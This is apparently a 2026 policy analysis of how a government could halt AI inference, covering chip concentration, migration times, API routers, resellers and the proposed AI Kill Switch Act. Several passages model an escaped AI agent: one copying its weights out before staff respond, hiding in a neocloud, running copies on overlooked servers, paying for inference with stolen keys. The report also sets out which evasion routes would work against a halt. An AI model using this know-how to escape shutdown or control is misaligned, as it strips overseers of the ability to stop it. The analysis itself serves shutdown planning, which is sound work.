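Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates who uses AI chips, not who owns them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's main AI lab 1 million and xAI 0.6 million. Together they were using 6.1 million, or about 38% of the chips then running if Epoch's estimate of 16 million is right. These figures are highly uncertain. DeepMind's, for example, could be from 1 million to 2.5 million.

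For a halt on one closed model, these figures are more useful than the ownership table. If OpenAI refused to stop its own model, a planner would have to go to only the five companies that rent it chips: Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and, more recently, Amazon and Google.

### How many operators for 70%, 90% and 99%

A halt on all advanced inference must reach many more operators. The table gives the number of owners a planner would have had to reach at the end of 2025, starting with the largest.

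| Share of computing power | Operators to reach | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5 | The hyperscalers |
| 90% | about 65 to 80 | Also CoreWeave, xAI, Tesla, 20 Chinese companies and 37 to 53 other large owners |
| 99% | about 260 to 860 | Also 200 to 780 smaller owners |

The first row rests on Epoch's figures alone. If the hyperscalers' true share is two-thirds, the planner has to add CoreWeave, which makes six.

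The other two rows need some guesswork. Both leave out gaming cards and use a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, which includes chips not yet installed. Both also assume that 20 companies hold all of China's officially purchased chips, which is a guess because Epoch does not divide the Chinese total by company.

Reaching 90% then takes another 1.28 million H100-equivalents from the "everyone else" row. Voltage Park, an American cloud company, has a cluster of 24,000 Nvidia chips, and Germany's JUPITER supercomputer has 23,536. Deutsche Telekom has 10,000 Blackwell chips in Munich, equivalent to about 23,000 H100s. If the larger owners in that row typically have 24,000 H100-equivalents each, the planner needs 53 of them. The number falls to 37 if the 15 neoclouds below CoreWeave own 50,000 each.

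Getting from 90% to 99% takes another 1.8 million H100-equivalents, and the number of operators involved depends heavily on their size. SoftBank and South Korea's Naver Cloud each have a cluster of 4,000 Blackwell chips, or about 9,200 H100-equivalents. India's E2E Networks and SK Telecom each have one about a quarter of that size. It would take 200 operators of the larger size or about 780 of the smaller to make up the difference, though fewer in practice because some owners have several clusters.

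SemiAnalysis' rental figures offer a rough check. Covering 95% of the rental market took a little over three times as many providers as covering 90%. If that pattern continued, covering 99% would take about 1,300. If instead the 209 providers on SemiAnalysis' 2025 list were the entire market, it would take at most about 185. The estimate of 260 to 860 falls between these two figures, which is reassuring, although the rental market doesn't include all the world's chips.

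China matters more than any of these assumptions. Even the lowest estimate puts smuggled chips at 1.5% of the world total, so a halt covering 99% would have to include some of them, which seems unlikely without the Chinese government's help. If China stayed out altogether, all other countries together could cover at most 87% to 93.5% of the total, depending on how many chips have been smuggled into China, so they might not reach even 90%.

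### Whether the last 1% matters

The table could be read as showing that the long tail hardly matters. Covering 99% of compute instead of 90% would take between 4 and 11 times as many operators. The last 1% is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, and the hyperscalers have 71 times as much, so if they shut down, very little of their work could fit on the remaining capacity. A government that wanted to end mass use of AI could concentrate on the first 80 operators and accept that some use would continue.

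But 200,000 H100-equivalents is still about twice all the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2023. It equals 25,000 eight-chip H200 servers.

The number of servers left uncovered is a better measure than the percentage covered when the goal is to halt one dangerous open-weight model or to find copies that an escaped agent is running. A group that wanted the model for weapons work would need only one or two of those servers, and so would the agent. The operators in the last 1% would also not be a random sample, because some would have received the order and kept running. Others would be universities and small companies that never received it.

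## Estimating how fast halted work could move

A server that a halt misses matters only if someone can move halted work onto it. One person who already has an idle server can restart an open-weight model the size of Kimi K2.6 in roughly 15 to 80 minutes. Moving everything the hyperscalers run would be far harder, because nearly every suitable chip elsewhere already has a user. In the first days, there might be room for only about 2% of that work.

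### The steps for one workload

Suppose a company runs K2.6 at a provider that obeys a halt, and wants to restart it elsewhere on a server with eight H200s. It first has to find one. Some of the best evidence on this step comes from spot instances, the spare machines that large clouds rent cheaply and can take back at short notice. Jeong, Song and colleagues (*ShuntServe*, 2026) monitored one Amazon region in the western United States for six days in March 2026. They could get H100 machines 28.64% of the time and could never get B200 machines.

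Searching in more places helps a lot. *SkyNomad* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tracked H100 machines in 13 Google Cloud locations for a week. Shortages rarely hit several locations at once, so at least one almost always had chips to spare. Earlier work cited in the paper found that a single region could go 72 hours without any. Both studies looked at hyperscalers, which a halt would probably close first. *SkyNomad* also looked for machines with one chip each, which are presumably easier to find than servers with eight. Finding chips could take minutes or days.

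Next the company needs an account. A marketplace or small cloud that takes card payments can open one in minutes. The largest clouds usually cap how many high-end chips a new customer may rent, and their staff may take days to raise the cap. Other providers want a contract first. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, most large neoclouds prefer to rent for at least a year.

The company can then copy the weights. A 500 GB file is 4,000 gigabits, so copying it at 10 gigabits a second takes 400 seconds, or about 7 minutes.

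| File | 10 gigabits a second | 1 gigabit a second | 100 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 GB (Kimi K2.6, minimum) | 7 minutes | 67 minutes | 11 hours |
| 1,561 GB (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 21 minutes | 3.5 hours | 35 hours |

These are best cases, since the slowest link on the route sets the speed and everyone who downloads from one source shares its connection. If 1,000 customers fetched 500 GB each from a source that could send 100 gigabits a second, the last would finish after about 11 hours. By Li and colleagues' figures, moving 500 GB between a cloud's regions costs only about $10 from the United States to Europe and $40 from Asia to the United States.

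Starting the serving software takes a few more minutes. In *InstantInfer*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) measured startup times of about 50 seconds for models under 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds for those around 70 billion and 300 seconds for those above 400 billion. The largest group includes DeepSeek-R1, whose file is slightly bigger than K2.6's, so five minutes is a reasonable guess for K2.6. K3.1 Pro would probably take longer.

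Finally, the company has to send its requests to the new server. Most serving programs accept requests in the same format, so for an in-house tool this can mean changing an address and a password. A public service may have to wait for the new address to spread across the internet, which can take minutes to hours, unless an API router already redirects its requests.

With a server and an account in place, the total for K2.6 is about 15 minutes on a fast connection and 75 to 80 on a slower one. That leaves little time to contain an agent. A 500 GB model could be copied out and started elsewhere within the 30 minutes that OpenAI's staff now have to rule out a false alarm, provided the agent had a fast outbound connection and a server waiting. If it broke into a neocloud, as Sutskever fears, it would not need to search for a server or open an account. Limiting outgoing traffic to 1 gigabit a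 second would make the copying take over an hour, and seems an easy precaution for a developer to take.

### What preparation saves

Engineers have put much of their effort into speeding up model start-up, the part of a move that matters least here. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, timed each stage of starting a 7-billion-parameter model. Loading the weights took only 7 of the 74 seconds. Compiling the model, or translating it into code tuned for the chip, took 24, and most of the rest went on setting up programs and working out how much memory was free. By sharing the compiled code between servers and keeping half-started programs ready, they cut start-up for models of up to 14 billion parameters from 57–85 seconds to 11–21. That saves a lot of time for a cloud company that starts models all day, but only about a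 minute for someone moving once after a halt.

A container that holds the serving program and its dependencies saves more time, because nobody has to install and debug the software on an unfamiliar machine. Without one, an inexperienced team could easily lose a day. Keeping a second copy of the weights on a disk at another provider avoids the 7 to 67 minutes of copying and costs little.

Some software also searches for available chips. SkyPilot, an open-source program that began at the University of California, Berkeley, lets a user describe a job once and then starts it on whichever of many clouds has suitable chips at a good price. Li and colleagues built a scheduler that keeps checking which regions have spare chips and moves long jobs, such as training runs, between them. In tests on real clouds, it cut costs by a factor of 1.25 to 3.96. Companies adopt such tools to save money. But a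 tool like this would treat a halt at one cloud as an ordinary shortage and try the next cloud on its list, so some halted work could move before anyone had decided to evade the halt.

Recovery can be quicker still when the replacement machines are already running. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, describes SpotServe, which resumes work within seconds of losing a spot instance. A system by Jeong and colleagues starts loading the model on a replacement during the short warning that a cloud provider gives before it takes a machine back. A halt order with a day's notice would give every operator a longer window to prepare replacements, enough to copy K3.1 Pro even at 1 gigabit a second.

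The most complete preparation is a standby contract, under which a customer pays for chips to sit idle until needed. The customer then doesn't have to find chips or open an account, the two steps that can take days. But the market rate for an H200 in late November 2026 was $6.53 an hour, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, so keeping eight idle would cost about $38,000 a month. Few companies would pay that as insurance against a halt. Many have similar protection at no extra cost because they already rent from two providers. If one closes, they can drop less urgent work at the other to make room for what they need to move.

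### What slows a move

The times above assume a model that runs on Nvidia chips, which most clouds have. Software written for Google's chips, TPUs (tensor processing units), needs changes to run on Nvidia's. Moving a large service from one to the other could take engineers weeks. This would delay the developer of a closed model more than someone with an open-weight model, because volunteers and chipmakers publish ready-made set-ups for open-weight models.

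Mixing chips causes trouble even for a company with plenty of engineers. Before SpaceX rented out Colossus 1, it had problems with mismatched chips and network delays when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*).

Stored data can be slower to move than the model. A company whose AI system searches a petabyte of its own documents would need over nine days to copy them at 10 gigabits a second. But it could leave them in place and send the model only what each question requires, if the old provider still gave access to storage. A planner who wants to stop inference without destroying people's records would presumably allow that access.

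Services with many users would move slowly or only in part. SemiAnalysis measured about eight coding sessions per B300 set-up for Kimi K3. At that rate, a service with 10,000 simultaneous sessions would need about 1,250 set-ups, which very few small providers could supply. The service would have to split its users among several hosts and go through quotas and contracts at each.

### What Amazon's customers did in 2026

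The closest thing to a real test began around the start of March 2026, when Iranian drones and missiles damaged Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. By 3 March, Amazon was telling customers there to move to its other regions and direct their traffic away from both countries (Fortune, 2026). CRN's *AWS Data Center ‘Disrupted’ By Drones In Middle East* described customers moving their work to other Amazon data centres, with the company's help, after further drone activity.

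Only Amazon can know how many customers moved and how long each took, and a planner should ask for that record. Public statements give a rough idea. On 30 April, two months into the disruption, Amazon said that both regions still could not support customers' applications, and full recovery could take nearly half a year, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). Tom's Hardware quotes Amazon as strongly recommending that customers in the Emirates migrate, while noting that some workloads there still ran normally. Since Amazon was still giving this advice, some customers probably did not move in the first week.

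Some customers could not easily move their work elsewhere. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* notes that government agencies, banks and healthcare providers often face strict rules about where they keep data. It also notes that greater distance adds delay, but an extra tenth of a second would hardly matter for a chatbot that takes several seconds to answer.

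Moving was easier for these customers than it would be in a halt, because Amazon's other regions were open and accepted the same accounts and software. If all of Amazon had closed, they would have had to start again with another provider. But many were presumably moving whole businesses, with databases and payment systems, whereas an inference service needs little more than a program and a file of weights. The slow exit from the Gulf is therefore decent evidence of how fast ordinary corporate customers move, but weak evidence of how fast a determined group could move one model.

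How quickly customers move their work also depends on how long they expect to be without service. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Microsoft's outage in November 2026 affected users from police departments and schools to OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers who expect their service back within hours have little reason to rebuild it elsewhere, so more of them would probably wait out a halt with a published end date than an open-ended one. But the article also cites an estimate from the software company New Relic that a serious outage costs a business $1.85 million an hour on average. At that price, even a difficult move soon costs less than waiting.

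### How much room there is elsewhere

When many customers try to move at once, the number of free chips matters more than the speed of any step. Nanos and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that GPU supply had "gone to zero", referring to what a new customer could rent. The market had been tight all year. In the spring, SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, a small order by industry standards, and half the providers it asked had sold out. Customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* marks on-demand rental as sold out in February, March and April.

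The shortage exists partly because most lenders finance neoclouds' chips against five-year contracts, which leaves few chips for short-term customers, as SemiAnalysis explains in an article on GPU loans. Demand has also been growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold, though it calls the comparison difficult. Contrary Research cites an estimate from brokers that demand exceeds supply by 50 to 1. That is probably too high, because a buyer who asks ten brokers for the same chips may be counted ten times.

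The market has loosened since September. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in recent weeks. According to the Chinese financial news report *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (财联社, 2026), rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's best chips fell by 30% to 40% within weeks. Parekh adds that Anthropic is giving up a cluster of about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX is now offering to new tenants from early 2027. At one copy per eight-chip server, that cluster could run 6,250 copies of K2.6.

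The newly vacant capacity seems suited to displaced inference. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said deployments of up to about 5,000 GPUs were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. Large clusters matter for training but not for serving a model.

One cause of the loosening is new American rules that stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres. SemiAnalysis expects the rules to make more chips available in the United States. A halt on a single open-weight model would also free chips, because a provider that stopped serving it would have idle servers. A customer could then rent one and run the model privately.

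### The displacement calculation

At the end of 2025 the hyperscalers owned about 14.2 million H100-equivalents and everyone else about 5.8 million. If existing users occupied 95% of the chips outside the hyperscalers, 290,000 H100-equivalents would be free. That is about 2% of the capacity that a halt at the hyperscalers would displace.

The 95% is an assumption, and since November it may be a little high. The table shows how much depends on it.

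| Chips outside the hyperscalers that take displaced work | H100-equivalents | Share of displaced work |
|---|---|---|
| The free 5% | 290,000 | 2% |
| The free 5% and a tenth of the occupied chips | 841,000 | 6% |
| 20%, if occupancy were only 80% | 1.16 million | 8% |
| All of them | 5.8 million | 41% |

Chinese companies own about 1 million of the 5.8 million, and foreign customers might not be able to rent those. Without them, the first row falls to 1.7%. The industry's growth during 2026 changes the percentages little if the hyperscalers' share has stayed the same.

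The calculation also treats all work as equally worth moving, but people would drop casual uses first and switch to smaller models where they could. If they wanted to keep only the most valuable tenth of what they ran at the hyperscalers, the free chips could run about a fifth of that tenth.

The 2% figure is encouraging for a halt on all advanced inference, because it means that shutting down five companies would end most of their customers' use of AI for at least some days, even if nobody else obeyed. It is not encouraging if the halt covers only one open-weight model, since 290,000 H100-equivalents is about 36,000 eight-chip servers.

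A closed model falls in between. If its developer complies with the halt, customers can only switch to a rival's model, which adds to the rival's load. A developer that refused to comply would need a great deal of computing capacity to move its whole business. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the free chips could have replaced about 17% of them.

### Whether high bidders could take occupied chips

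Someone who badly wants chips that are already in use can get them by offering more than the current user pays. SemiAnalysis saw customers competing to pay $14 an hour per chip for B200 spot instances at Amazon, which a cloud can take back from users at short notice. At that price, an eight-chip server costs about $2,700 a day. Two servers, enough for K3.1 Pro, cost about $5,400 a day, and a group that thought the model essential could pay several times as much.

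Contracts slow this down but do not prevent it. SpaceX's leases with Anthropic and Google let either side leave on 90 days' notice, so a higher bid could take months to free those chips. But tenants can sublet their chips much sooner. SemiAnalysis heard of customers who divided up their clusters and sublet them, and The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suggests that the practice continued into December. A tenant may also have idle chips under contract, where it could run halted work without renting more.

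Other evidence suggests that bidding would move fewer chips than it would in a simple auction. In the spring shortage, customers with on-demand machines refused to give them up even as prices rose. Providers also tend to fix their on-demand prices and rarely change them, so a newcomer with more money often finds the machines sold out. The 6% row in the table, in which bidders take a tenth of the occupied chips, seems plausible for the first weeks, though nobody has tested it.

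How much this matters depends again on the aim. If the aim is to halt all advanced inference, many of the occupied chips would already be doing work the halt is meant to stop. Outbidding their users would change who ran AI more than how much of it ran, and the total could not exceed what all 5.8 million H100-equivalents can do. If the aim is to stop one open-weight model or an agent's copies, each successful bid can put that model on a server that was doing harmless work. A planner with that aim should count every capable server as a possible host, occupied or not.

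During a long halt, new chips would also add to the free capacity. Parekh cites a JPMorgan forecast that 23.3 million AI chips will ship in 2027. If operators outside the hyperscalers received 29% of them, in line with their present share of computing power, they would get about 560,000 chips a month, nearly twice the 290,000 H100-equivalents that were free at the start. Installation takes three to six months, so new chips would hardly affect the first month of a halt. By the sixth month, most of the free capacity could be in machines built after the halt began.

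## Closing API routers and resold access

Restarting a large model on a new server takes at least 15 minutes, but customers of an API router may never need to do it. If the company running their model shuts it down, the router can send the next request to another company already running the same model, usually within seconds. A halt that closes these companies one at a time would therefore hardly affect the router's customers. Routers cannot switch providers this way for a closed model, because the developer controls every copy. If a router cooperates with a halt, it can cut its customers off from every provider of an open-weight model at once.

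### How a router picks a provider

When OpenRouter agreed in August to join the payments company Stripe, it described itself as the largest service of its kind, used by over 10 million developers and companies (OpenRouter, 2026). In early September, its home page advertised more than 500 models and 80 providers, the companies that run the models. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) counts 374 models that customers pay for. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) found 103 providers listed on 26 August, 82 of which had traffic that day.

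Customers use one account and send every request to one address, naming the model they want. The router picks a provider that offers it, forwards the request and returns the answer. According to OpenRouter's failover guide, published in June, its router first looked for providers with no significant outage in the last 30 seconds. Among those it favoured cheaper ones, weighting each by the inverse square of its price, so a provider charging $1 per million tokens was nine times as likely to be the first choice as one charging $3. By mid-November, OpenRouter had replaced this with a system that also weighs speed and reliability.

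By default, the router tries another provider of the same model if the first returns a server error, doesn't respond or already has too many requests. Customers normally pay only for the attempt that succeeds. They can also list other models to try if every provider of the first model fails.

The guide gives no switching time, but a few seconds seems a fair estimate. A provider can refuse a request in well under a second, and the router has to wait only when it gets no reply.

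A router sends a request to another provider only when it detects an error. If a provider simply switched off a halted model, the router would send the request elsewhere and the customer would probably notice nothing. A halt order could instead require providers to return an ordinary answer explaining that the model had been halted. The router would treat that answer as a success and pass it on to the customer.

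### When a closed model stops

OpenRouter's home page illustrates failover with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which the router can reach through Anthropic, Google or Amazon's Bedrock service. If Anthropic stopped the model on its own service but Google and Amazon did not, the router would treat this as an outage at Anthropic and send requests to the other two. Once all three had stopped, it could only return an error or switch to another model on the customer's list. Resellers would lose the model at the same time.

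Amazon may need two notices, one for Bedrock and one for Claude Platform on AWS (Amazon's cloud), which Vantage lists separately. On 26 August, about 259 billion tokens went through Claude Platform on AWS and 252 billion through Bedrock, although Bedrock also sells other developers' models.

The order should also name every version it covers, since even OpenAI overlooked a checkpoint in July. Some OpenRouter customers still use Claude Sonnet 4.5, an old model, and OpenRouter devoted a newsletter issue to them.

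### When one provider of an open-weight model stops

*So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) reproduces a chart comparing how well providers run DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, an open-weight model. The chart is dated 7 September, covers the previous 32 days and names 32 providers. Moustafa's text puts the number offering V4 Flash at about 20, so some of the 32 may not have offered the model throughout. The 32 range from CoreWeave, Alibaba and Baidu to little-known firms such as Mancer and Makora. Two, AkashML and Io Net, come from token-paid networks.

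The router could keep offering the model if even one of the 32 providers carried on. Getting all of them to stop would be hard even if nearly every provider were willing. If each independently had a 95% chance of obeying, the chance that all of them obeyed would be 0.95³², or about 19%. At 99% each, it would be about 72%.

A single remaining small provider would not be enough to serve everyone. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that a newer DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash-1017, handled 65 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week to 22 November. That averages about 107 million tokens a second, far more than a small provider is likely to manage. The provider would turn most requests away, though a determined group could keep retrying or buy from it directly.

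Some customers would also get worse results after a switch. On a test of how well a model uses software tools, DeepSeek's own service scored 81% and DigitalOcean's 58%, although both run the same weights. An agent that worked well on DeepSeek's service might often fail on DigitalOcean's. Most providers came within five to seven points of DeepSeek, though, so the drop in quality would probably not deter many customers.

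### Removing a model at the router

If OpenRouter took V4 Flash off its list, its customers would lose all 32 providers at once, including any that had ignored the halt order or never received it.

OpenRouter has shown that it can act against providers within days. On 19 November the security company Dragos published evidence that intruders had been reading customers' prompts at several AI providers. By 22 November OpenRouter had dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints (each one provider's version of one model) from its list of those that don't store prompts, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). Removing a model should be no harder technically, but OpenRouter might be reluctant to remove a heavily used one. V4.1-Flash-1017 alone accounted for 31% of its tokens in the week of that announcement.

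OpenRouter has also become a more useful place for a government to intervene. On 16 November, Hugging Face replaced its own router for language models with OpenRouter's (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces*, 2026). Stripe had completed its purchase of OpenRouter six days earlier, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、AIモデル選択基盤「OpenRouter」の買収を完了、収益とコスト最適化を支援* (2026). As a large payments company, Stripe presumably has lawyers who can deal with a government order quickly.

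But delisting a model doesn't shut down the machines that run it. The 32 providers would still have the weights and could serve anyone who came to them directly. A provider could also offer the same model through the router under another name, and the router would have to test the model to recognize it.

If a halt covered all advanced inference, the router could simply shut down. A database failure shut it down for about 50 minutes in August 2025.

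### How much traffic a router carries

OpenRouter handled 790 trillion tokens in October, nearly 25 times January's total, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). Yicai Global cautions that such figures are a poor guide to the whole market because they leave out developers' own services, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models companies run themselves.

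Customer spending gives a rough idea of OpenRouter's share of inference. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates the company's annual revenue at $140 million as of July, and Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics* puts its fee at 5% to 5.5%. Customers were therefore spending about $2.5 billion to $2.8 billion a year through it. That is about half of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue, and CoreWeave owned only 4% of the world's AI computing power. The comparison is crude, and OpenRouter has grown a lot since July, but most inference almost certainly goes elsewhere.

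The share is probably higher for open-weight models, though nobody seems to know by how much. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls every available measurement of open-model use "incredibly imprecise" and has seen no breakdown from the hyperscalers. A government planning a halt could ask the hyperscalers for that breakdown.

### What customers could do next

If OpenRouter alone removed a model, some of its customers would switch to another router, and others could open an account directly with one of the providers. Frontier's *Rent the Models. Own the Rules* (2026) profiles 56 routers and gateways, though companies use some of these only to manage their own staff's access. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled 56% of tokens in August on a public router run by the software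 company Vercel.

Some customers run the router themselves. LiteLLM's *Router* describes software that spreads requests over several providers and retries when one fails. Because this software runs on the customer's own computer, no router company can remove a model from it. But the customer still needs an account with each provider, so they lose the model when the providers stop serving it.

Nous Research's agent software, Hermes Agent, lets users set in advance which providers may serve each model. An example in its instructions restricts GPT-6 Astra to OpenAI, but for Kimi K2.6 it tries Moonshot first and then Together, a cloud company. If Moonshot stopped serving K2.6, an agent set up this way would try Together instead.

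### Resellers and stolen accounts

Some people buy access from sellers that no router lists. Ordinary resellers have a contract with the company that runs the model. Some unauthorized resellers spread their customers' requests over a pool of accounts, so the developer sees many small customers instead of one large business. Others use credentials stolen from paying customers.

If the developer of a closed model switches it off, these sellers lose access to it even if no one has found them. Closing accounts achieves less, because a seller may have others, and if the access was stolen, the victim loses it too. With an open-weight model, a seller that loses its account at one provider can open another elsewhere.

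Closing accounts is more useful when the model is meant to stay available to other people. For instance, if an agent were buying inference with a stolen key (the password that identifies a customer's program), cancelling the key would stop those requests without affecting anyone but the key's owner.

Dragos' research gives some idea of how hard these sellers are to trace. Between July and November, the researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake credentials for an empty Amazon account. When someone tried the credentials, they could tell which prompt that person had read.

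*OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the research, says requests sent through a router often pass through more than one intermediary before reaching the machine that runs the model. Dragos also found resale marketplaces where each request goes to the lowest bidder. The sellers it traced appeared to be individuals using home internet connections.

Even a provider on a router's list may be reselling someone else's service. Atlas Cloud, one of the 32 names on the DeepSeek chart, resells models from the Chinese developer MiniMax. If a halt covered one of those models, an order to Atlas Cloud alone would leave MiniMax's own service running.

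Break-ins can take months to detect. At least three providers showed signs of one, and all three learned of it from Dragos. *OpenRouter Boots Three AI Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the earliest break-in began in mid-July, about four months before Dragos published. Unauthorised resale may be easier to find because a reseller, unlike an intruder, has to attract customers. Still, it would be unwise to count on finding most of it in the first weeks of a halt.

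The slow detection is more worrying if the aim is to stop copies that an agent is running. A provider that overlooks an intruder reading its customers' prompts could also overlook one running an extra model on its servers.

### What to do first in each case

For a closed model, the planner should start by asking the developer which versions exist and which clouds may serve them. The developer and those clouds should stop at the same agreed time, because a router will send requests to any of them still serving the model. Routers should then delist the model and report any request for it that still succeeds. A success after the deadline would mean that someone had missed a route or was running a stolen copy. Nobody has to find resellers before the shutdown. If some users are to keep access, for example to study the model's dangers, the developer should cancel all other accounts and watch the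 remaining ones for resale.

For an open-weight model, the planner should first save the routers' lists of providers, and each provider's traffic if the routers will share it. This has to happen before any announcement, since providers that plan to keep running the model may remove their names. Orders should then go to all the providers at once, and the routers should delist the model when the orders take effect. Delisting it days earlier would give customers time to open accounts with providers still running the model, while delisting it later would let failover keep sending requests to any providers that had not yet stopped.

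After that, the planner can look for providers that sell directly, resellers, and the same model under a new name. The planner can leave people who have downloaded the weights and run them on rented servers until last, because the routers have no record of them.

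## Finding the legal power to order small operators to stop

To halt an open-weight model, a government needs the legal power to order every provider to stop at the same time. No American law in force was written for this purpose. The main bill before Congress would create a shutdown power but leave out nearly every small operator. A chip rule that took effect in November 2026 applies to some small data centres abroad, depending on their location and customers.

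### How export law stopped two closed models

The American government has already caused one halt by using export controls, which were meant for something else. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed them on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

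This worked because Anthropic could cut off every user itself. A small company serving an open-weight model would find it just as hard to tell foreigners from Americans, but the department would first have to find every such company.

### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites the "awkward" use of export law in June as one reason for the bill.

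The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) narrowly defines the systems and companies it covers. The system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. The company must run the system, or something that incorporates it, and offer it to others through an API or a hosted service. The company and its affiliates must also have earned a combined total of at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

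An H200 cost $6.53 an hour to rent in late November, so $100 million buys about 15 million chip-hours, or roughly 7,000 chips for three months. If an open-weight model cost less than $100 million to develop, nobody who runs it is covered. The revenue test is even harder for a small provider to meet, since $500 million is about a fifth of the annual rate at which all of OpenRouter's customers together were spending in July.

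Even if Kimi K3.1 Pro passes the $100 million test, the bill would not cover a small neocloud, a marketplace host or a volunteer with the model on their machines.

| Operator | Covered as drafted? | Could a new definition cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Small neocloud selling access to the model | No, it earns too little | Yes, with a lower revenue test |
| Marketplace host renting out a whole server | No, the tenant runs the model | Only if the definition also included owners of machines |
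| Volunteer | No, and the bill exempts non-commercial use | No |

Even a neocloud that earns billions is in the same position as the marketplace host if it rents whole servers to an AI developer, because the developer runs the model.

The last column of the table depends on a power to redefine who is covered. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after, the department would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems. It would have to consider the cost to small businesses, but also national security and the way developers release their weights, which gives it some grounds for covering small hosts of open-weight models. It could not use this power to remove the exemption for those who run a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, so a university that ran the model purely for research would stay exempt.

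The revenue test also seems to miss new models. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro in November 2026, so a company that earned a billion dollars from it in 2027 might not be covered until 2028, unless the department counted K3.1 Pro as the same system as K3.

The bill is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends and will join the House Democratic leadership in January. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked for unanimous consent in September to advance a similar bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a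 power to block unsafe models that Senate negotiators have been drafting, though blocking a release does not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

### What an order under the bill could do

The bill gives no general power to halt AI, even against the companies it covers. The department could act only after a "covered incident". One kind is unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage. The others are interfering with a shutdown, hiding something from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a loss of control. Test results showing that a closed model could help someone build a weapon would not be enough. The department also could not order a halt to all advanced inference, because each order goes to the company where the incident occurred.

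The definition of a loss of control includes a system gaining access to its own weights without authorisation. An agent that copied itself onto a neocloud's servers would therefore trigger the power. But the order would go to the developer, and the neocloud would probably be too small for the power to cover.

The department would then depend on the neocloud's voluntary cooperation or on older law. In 2021, a US court let the FBI delete hackers' tools from hundreds of private mail servers without asking the owners first. A court might also let investigators delete copies of an AI agent if they knew where the copies were.

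It is unclear whether the bill would have covered the July attack on Hugging Face. Lieu's office says the bill addresses that incident, but Broadband Breakfast points out that it excludes incidents during structured testing, and that OpenAI had not released the model. The testing exclusion may not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs by 8 July. But OpenAI did not offer the research model to anyone, so the bill would still not cover that model.

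Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company that earned $500 million from a system would owe all of it after 25 days. Many small providers could not pay one day's maximum fine, so if the department extended the bill to them, it would presumably fine them much less.

### What the chip rule reaches

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the rule that took effect on 19 November. Since 2009, the bureau had held that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy.

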